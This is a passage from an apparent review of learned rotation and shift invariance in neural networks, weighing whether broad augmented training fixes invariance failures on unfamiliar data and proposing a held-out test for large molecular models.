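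A network can also remain invariant but lose accuracy when the data change, because invariance does not reduce the error of the orbit average, which can grow without limit on new orbits. The penalised network for quarter turns lost accuracy this way under drift, while its outputs remained stable.

### Does broad training data solve the problem?

The strongest reply to the pessimistic results is that they come from small networks and narrow datasets. A model trained on millions of varied examples, with random rotations throughout, will rarely meet anything unfamiliar. Learned invariance then needs to hold only where the training data are dense, and it does hold there. Several of the measurements support this. Sensitivity to shifts almost vanished for typical photographs, molecular models reached an equivariance error of 2% of the loss or less within minutes of training, and augmentation over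 all rotations reduced the failure of ordinary world models from more than tenfold to between 6% and 46%. Gruver and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models are more equivariant.

Training on randomly rotated inputs largely solves the problem of unfamiliar orientations. Rotations form a compact group, so random sampling covers all of them, and anyone who knows the symmetry can generate the samples with very little computation.

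The reply is weaker for the objects themselves, because augmentation adds no new ones. Azulay and Weiss's networks had trained on more than a million photographs with random crops, but they were still unstable on photographs with unusual composition. Photographers' habits had limited the range of compositions in the training data. Kvinge and colleagues found a related effect when they trained four image classifiers on aerial pictures of ships, in which orientation is arbitrary. Classifiers that started from weights trained on ImageNet, where few objects appear upside down, had less rotation-invariant internal features than those that started from random weights, although they tended to be slightly more accurate.

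An error that is small on average can still matter in practice, as it did for Orb-v3 on the crystal benchmark. In closed-loop control, the augmented world models had about 7% higher error at unseen orientations than at seen ones.

None of these studies tests large models on unfamiliar data. Shen and colleagues measured large models on familiar molecules, while Lyle, Kvinge and Moskalev measured small models on unfamiliar images. One could test this directly by training a large model with data augmentation, holding out whole families of molecules, and reporting the invariance error and accuracy separately for the held-out families.
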